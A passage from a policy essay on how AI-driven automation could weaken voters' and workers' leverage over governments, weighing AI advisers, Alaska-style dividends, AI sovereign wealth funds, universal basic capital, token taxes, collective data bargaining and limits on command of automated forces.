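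Open-weight models offer a way out of this dependence. Their makers cannot change a copy that someone runs on their own computer, and researchers can test exactly the same version. But the model still has whatever slant its maker trained into it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes how the Chinese government has promoted AI while tightening censorship, as Chinese models have begun to spread abroad. Other developers can retrain an open model to remove some of this slant, but its users then have to trust those developers.

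Universities and public bodies could also provide nonprofit AI advisers. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes one that asks people what values lie behind their views on a ballot measure and what might change their minds. Its makers are still testing whether it helps. An adviser run directly by the government would have a conflict of interest on questions about the government, so it would need independent management, perhaps with rival parties represented equally.

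An owner's slant would do the most harm where people have no other adviser. Shulman describes how an authoritarian government could train AI to make citizens as loyal as possible. Officials would use the same systems, so the country's next leaders might sincerely believe the propaganda. In a democracy with several competing advisers and a free press, a slanted adviser would be easier to expose and might do no more damage than a partisan newspaper. But if most voters relied on one or two advisers whose owners wanted the same policies, better AI would leave voters with less control than before.

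### When campaigns and governments have better AI

Even honest AI advisers could leave voters at a disadvantage if politicians had better systems. Campaigns are already studying what chatbots tell people about their candidates. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned firm, that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week. Hall expects parties to write their websites for AI to read, much as companies write theirs for search engines. The Japanese Communist Party shows how much a party might gain from this, whether or not it had AI in mind.

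Cheap AI persuasion could help poorer campaigns as well as rich ones. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33, and a million would cost about £33 million. AI could hold the same conversations for a small fraction of that. But a campaign would still have to get a million people to talk to its chatbot for 14 minutes, and rich campaigns can buy more attention.

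Requiring campaign chatbots to write at human speed and length might remove most of AI's advantage over human persuaders, if the experiments are a good guide. The rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts or foreign groups, and it would limit how much an honest chatbot could teach people.

Governments also hold information that the public does not. A minister could use AI to search thousands of regulations for a change that would be worth billions to a donor and that voters would be unlikely to notice. Voters' AI advisers might find the change if its details were public, but even an equally capable AI would be of little use to voters if the minister kept those details secret. Only disclosure laws can narrow this gap in information, though competing advisers and open-weight models can bring voters' AI closer to the government's in ability.

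Unequal access to AI advisers would usually weaken the case for them without reversing it. A voter with a free adviser can still learn that hospital waiting times have doubled, even if the health minister has a much better one. The case would reverse if AI helped governments hide their failures more than it helped voters find them. A government could cause this by controlling the data that voters' advisers rely on, for example by ceasing to publish waiting times.

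## Policies meant to keep or replace citizens' leverage

Even voters with honest advice and complete data need a way to make a government act on what they know. Most proposals for an automated economy start with the state taxing the income from machines and sharing it out. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

Suppose a household lives on $2,500 a month, $2,000 of which comes from the government. The government could cut the household's income by four-fifths and would lose almost nothing if the household stopped cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting a burden. The state would protect people from the economy, but its own reasons for protecting them would still weaken.

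A policy meant to keep or replace citizens' leverage should give them something they can withhold, or at least something that is hard to take away. An electrician who can't be replaced can refuse to work. A retired couple has no work to withhold, but if they own their house outright, the government would need a court order and someone to carry out the eviction to take it, whereas officials could end a monthly payment just by not sending it.

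In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the labour economist David Autor and his co-author Thompson (2026) raise a different worry, that democracy might not last if most people are "perceived as claimants but not as gainful contributors". They point out that most democracies once limited the vote to men who owned land, and that American lawmakers still impose punitive restrictions on working-age adults without jobs.

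That stigma might fade if almost nobody worked, because claimants would then be the majority. But Autor and Thompson think a crisis could come much earlier, if labour's share of income fell sharply while many people still had jobs. Workers might then resent paying for a large minority without jobs. Stigma and lost leverage also call for different remedies. If a government paid people to do jobs that machines do better, those people might look like contributors, but nobody would lose much if they went on strike.

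### Cash payments

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of what the federal government collected in 2024. No country yet pays all its adults enough to live on.

While employers still need workers, a monthly payment from the state would increase workers' economic leverage. With $1,000 a month, striking bakers could hold out longer, and any baker could turn down a bad job. Once machines could run the bakery, bakers would need the payment far more, but it would give them no power over the owner.

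The rules of the scheme affect how easily a government could abuse that dependence. If officials can stop an individual's payments, perhaps for attending a banned protest, they can easily punish dissent. An equal, unconditional payment to everyone is safer because the government cannot cut it for critics without also cutting it for supporters, though it could still reduce the payment for everyone.

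### How well Alaskans protected their dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature may not spend the fund's principal, but a simple majority can spend the earnings. An ordinary law set the dividend at roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years.

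For more than thirty years, politicians followed that formula. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, and 83 per cent said no. The vote was only advisory, but the dividend survived. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut it from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the formula amount.

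Voters could punish politicians for the cut but could not reverse it. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full dividend and to repay what Walker had taken. The legislature refused because paying the full amount would have required deep cuts to services or new taxes. High oil prices helped raise the payment to $3,284 in 2022, but in 2025 it was $1,000, compared with about $3,800 under the old formula. The first dividend was also $1,000, but after inflation the 2025 payment was worth about 30 per cent as much.

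Meanwhile, the fund grew to more than $80 billion. The constitution protected the principal, and nobody spent it. Only an ordinary law and public support protected the dividend, and they were enough until the state ran short of money. The money the state withheld helped pay for schools and other services, which many Alaskans preferred. But a household that lived on the dividend would have lost half its income in one year, even though the state still needed its residents' work.

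### Public funds and who votes their shares

Several proposals in 2026 would give the public a share of AI companies rather than tax their profits later. The largest is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, the biggest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their stock. The resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5 per cent dividend would give each American a little over $1,000 a year. Paying everyone $20,000 a year would require a fund nearly 20 times as large.

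A commission of seven people would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners could block decisions that harmed the public, which would give them, rather than citizens, real leverage over the companies. A president with a loyal Senate might fill the commission with allies and gain half the votes in every large AI company. Citizens would receive a dividend much like Alaska's, but a later Congress could redirect the money.

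A fund would also give voters a reason to favour lenient regulation of AI companies. If a new safety law cut the value of the fund's shares by 20 per cent, the dividend would fall by about $200 per person. The government, as part owner, would lose money too if it regulated the companies heavily or let them fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

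OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its proposals as a starting point for discussion and had drawn more than 400 responses by June. The Decoder reports that the proposals include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and a fund that would pass the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. The fund would include people who own no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, but OpenAI left open who would pay for it.

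President Trump likes the general idea too. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as wanting to give Americans "a partnership in this revolution". The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public equity in AI companies. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the returns. Byrne is a member of Parliament, but the proposal is personal and not government policy.

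The public seems to support these policies more than politicians do. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports a July poll in which most Americans wanted AI firms to hand over half their stock, but Sanders' bill has not passed. Norway shows that a democracy can run a very large fund well, but it has done so while its citizens still worked and paid taxes.

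### Shares that people own themselves

Autor and Thompson prefer "universal basic capital", which would give every person a stake in productive assets from birth. A basic income needs political support every year, whereas people keep a share they own unless someone takes it. Taking property from millions of people is also more conspicuous than cutting a budget, and courts have more experience stopping it. They hope that voters who own part of the machines will be seen less as claimants.

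They attach three conditions: the ownership stakes must be large enough to provide a meaningful income, people must not be able to sell them immediately to the rich, and the shares must carry a say in how companies are run. Russia shows the risk of early sales. In 1992 the government gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who were short of money sold their vouchers cheaply, while managers and other insiders gained control of much of Russian industry.

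The United States has started a small version for children. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, and Elon Musk will add two SpaceX shares to every active account. The accounts now hold more than $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026).

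That is about $26 for each American, compared with roughly $20,000 in Sanders' fund. If the government's $1,000 grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18, and a 5 per cent return on that would pay $120 a year. Children whose families, the ones needing the least help, added a lot of money could end up with a useful sum.

Ownership can also lose its value without confiscation. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's observation that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting from a strong position. People who own shares in today's AI companies could similarly fall behind the owners of companies that do not exist yet. A broad fund that kept buying new companies would reduce this risk.

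Shares give small owners little to withhold. If a million people each own one share and sell in protest, other investors buy the shares and the company carries on. Small owners could do more by voting together, but wealthy founders often hold special shares that carry most of the votes.

Computing power might be a better asset to withhold. In 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of an advanced model's computing power to use, resell or donate. If citizens owned 30 per cent of a country's AI capacity and withdrew it together, the withdrawal would hurt businesses much as a strike does. But this works only if citizens can switch the capacity off. If a citizen's share is an entry in an AI company's database, the company can cancel it, and the owner can only sue.

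### Taxing the use of AI

A government needs new revenue if work no longer provides it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε reflects how strongly taxable income from work responds to tax. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5 per cent of output when workers receive 60 per cent of income, and about 9 per cent when they receive 10 per cent.

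Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and produce, and AI companies already charge developers for them. At a tax rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. The company that supplies the computing power would check the token count. If it could not, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and auditors could inspect the model as a last resort. People who run open-weight models on their own computers would be much harder to tax, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

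A token tax would go to the country where people use the AI, even if the model runs elsewhere. Portugal could raise money from a Californian company's service without waiting for the company to report profits in Portugal. But the United States might retaliate. Canada abandoned its tax on large technology companies' digital services in 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues discuss the danger that AI superpowers could veto a token tax.

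The tax would probably do little to discourage firms from replacing workers, because it would cover only final consumption. A family that paid for an AI tutor would owe tax, but a translation agency that bought tokens to replace its 40 translators would not, since it would use the tokens to produce translations for sale. Irwin and colleagues exempt such business use to avoid discouraging investment. The exemption also means that the revenue would have to come from sales to consumers. At a rate of 10 per cent, replacing even a tenth of American income tax would take about $2.4 trillion a year in taxable AI sales.

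A token tax gives citizens nothing to withhold except their purchases. If they live on state payments, withholding those purchases would matter little, because the tax would only return some of the state's own money. The revenue could fund schools or a dividend, but voters would still need another way to ensure that it did. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around these taxes as they cost more, and countries that tax less gain an advantage.

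### Bargaining over data

AI companies still need information from people, including new writing, research and records of how people work. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that the people who produce this information should negotiate as a group. Journalists, scientists or patients would appoint an organization they trusted to bargain over payment, how a company could use the information and what the company had to disclose.

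Bargaining individually with AI companies is almost useless because information is so easy to copy. If ten newspapers report the same election result, an AI company needs only one of them, so each will accept a low price rather than get nothing. If all ten refuse together, the company has to negotiate or do without their reporting. But competing newspapers that agree on terms may break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to state clearly which agreements are legal and to create new exemptions where necessary.

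This proposal comes closest to replacing a strike, because it gives people something to withhold. They would also have to stop AI companies from getting the information by other means, such as copying it from a website. They cannot take back what companies have already collected, so their leverage depends on whether new work, such as an article or experiment, is worth paying for. A local newspaper that is the only one covering council meetings could bargain this way, but most people would gain little bargaining power from withholding their holiday photographs.

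The need for human data could also shrink as AI learns more from problems with checkable answers and does more of the research that used to require people. Vincent and colleagues' proposal might therefore give some professions bargaining power for several years but not protect them under full automation. Those professions could use that time to win ownership or legal rights that would outlast the need for their data.

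### AI that works for individuals

Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful than compensate them once they no longer are. They compare AI with bronze and iron, which each changed who held power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have weapons made from it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. Drago and Laine want developers to build the kinds of AI that would also spread power more widely.

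Their programme has three parts: preventing AI catastrophes without putting one institution in charge, spreading AI that helps people do more instead of replacing them, and making institutions more democratic. As an example of the second part, a plumber might have an AI on her own computer that handles quotes, accounts and advertising, and learns from her jobs without sending what it learns to a large company. She could then compete with a chain that has office staff for these tasks, and the chain could not buy her experience from the AI's supplier.

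*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that developers must distribute power from the start, because concentrating power first may not lead to a decentralized future. It compares this with bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

The plumber keeps her leverage as long as she adds something the chain cannot easily get, such as manual skill or customers' trust. If a robot and a cheap AI could do the whole job, her own AI would earn her no more than anyone could earn by renting the same machines. Under full automation, this programme becomes another way of spreading ownership. It is much stronger before then, when it could slow the loss of bargaining power and give people time to use the power they still have.

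Spreading powerful AI also spreads the ability to misuse it. A group that wanted to make a biological weapon might find an unrestricted model on its own computer very useful, which is why Drago and Laine pair wider access with better defences. If those defences fail, the public may demand the central control that Drago and Laine want to avoid.

### Limits on who can command automated forces

Any right to income or property depends on what happens when a government breaks the law. The US Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the army for policing, but it works partly because officers can refuse illegal orders, so a force made up of machines would need some other safeguard.

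Governments could divide control of automated units, for example by requiring three of five people to approve any use of them inside the country: the president, the leaders of the two largest parties in parliament, the chief justice and the head of the armed forces. A president who wanted to use the units to close parliament would then have to persuade two of the others, each of whom would have a good reason to refuse. The engineers who update the machines could still get around the rule, so several independent teams would have to check each update. A country could exempt defence against foreign attack, where waiting for approval might be disastrous.

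A simpler rule would allow only human police to control crowds. Thousands of ordinary people could then still refuse an order, which would protect citizens without relying on software. In the example of 5,000 riot police and 50 machine operators, keeping the police would cost an extra $200 million a year in wages, which seems cheap for a rich country. A government could repeal the rule, but it would then have to buy and deploy the machines, which would give people some warning.

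### Acting early and the cost of being wrong

Voters can demand these policies most effectively while governments and employers still need them. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Autor and Thompson also argue for starting soon, because capital ownership would take decades to spread if only recent and future newborns received it. If wages collapsed within 20 years, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the oldest recipients would barely be adults, and most voters would have received nothing.

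A law passed early also has to stay in force after citizens lose the leverage they used to win it. Alaska's experience suggests putting the most important protections in a constitution, where a simple majority cannot remove them. But constitutional protections make mistakes harder to correct. If Alaska's constitution had guaranteed the full dividend, the state would have had to cut services or raise taxes when oil prices fell, even if most voters preferred a smaller payment.

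Some policies would do much more harm than others if adopted too soon. Wage insurance would be worth having even if automation proved slow. Autor and Thompson describe an American programme that paid people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages, usually for a limited time, such as two years. These workers found jobs about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. But wage insurance would not help people who could not find work at any wage.

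Giving every American newborn $10,000 would cost about $36 billion a year, or roughly 0.5 per cent of federal spending. If AI changed the economy less than expected, those children would still have some savings. Rules on automated forces would be a small burden on a country that hardly used them. Taking half the stock of AI companies would be much riskier, because investors who feared a second tax might put less money into useful technology or take it abroad. A high token tax could also keep people from using an AI tutor or medical adviser that would have helped them, without saving any jobs.

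A government could reduce the risk by passing a tax that rises automatically as labour's share of business output falls. For example, it could set the token tax at 1 per cent now and add one percentage point for each point that the share fell below 50 per cent. The tax would stay at 1 per cent if the share remained near its current 52.7 per cent, but would rise to 11 per cent without a new vote if the share fell to 40 per cent. AI companies would have the strongest reason to seek repeal just as the tax began to rise, when workers would have less power to defend it.
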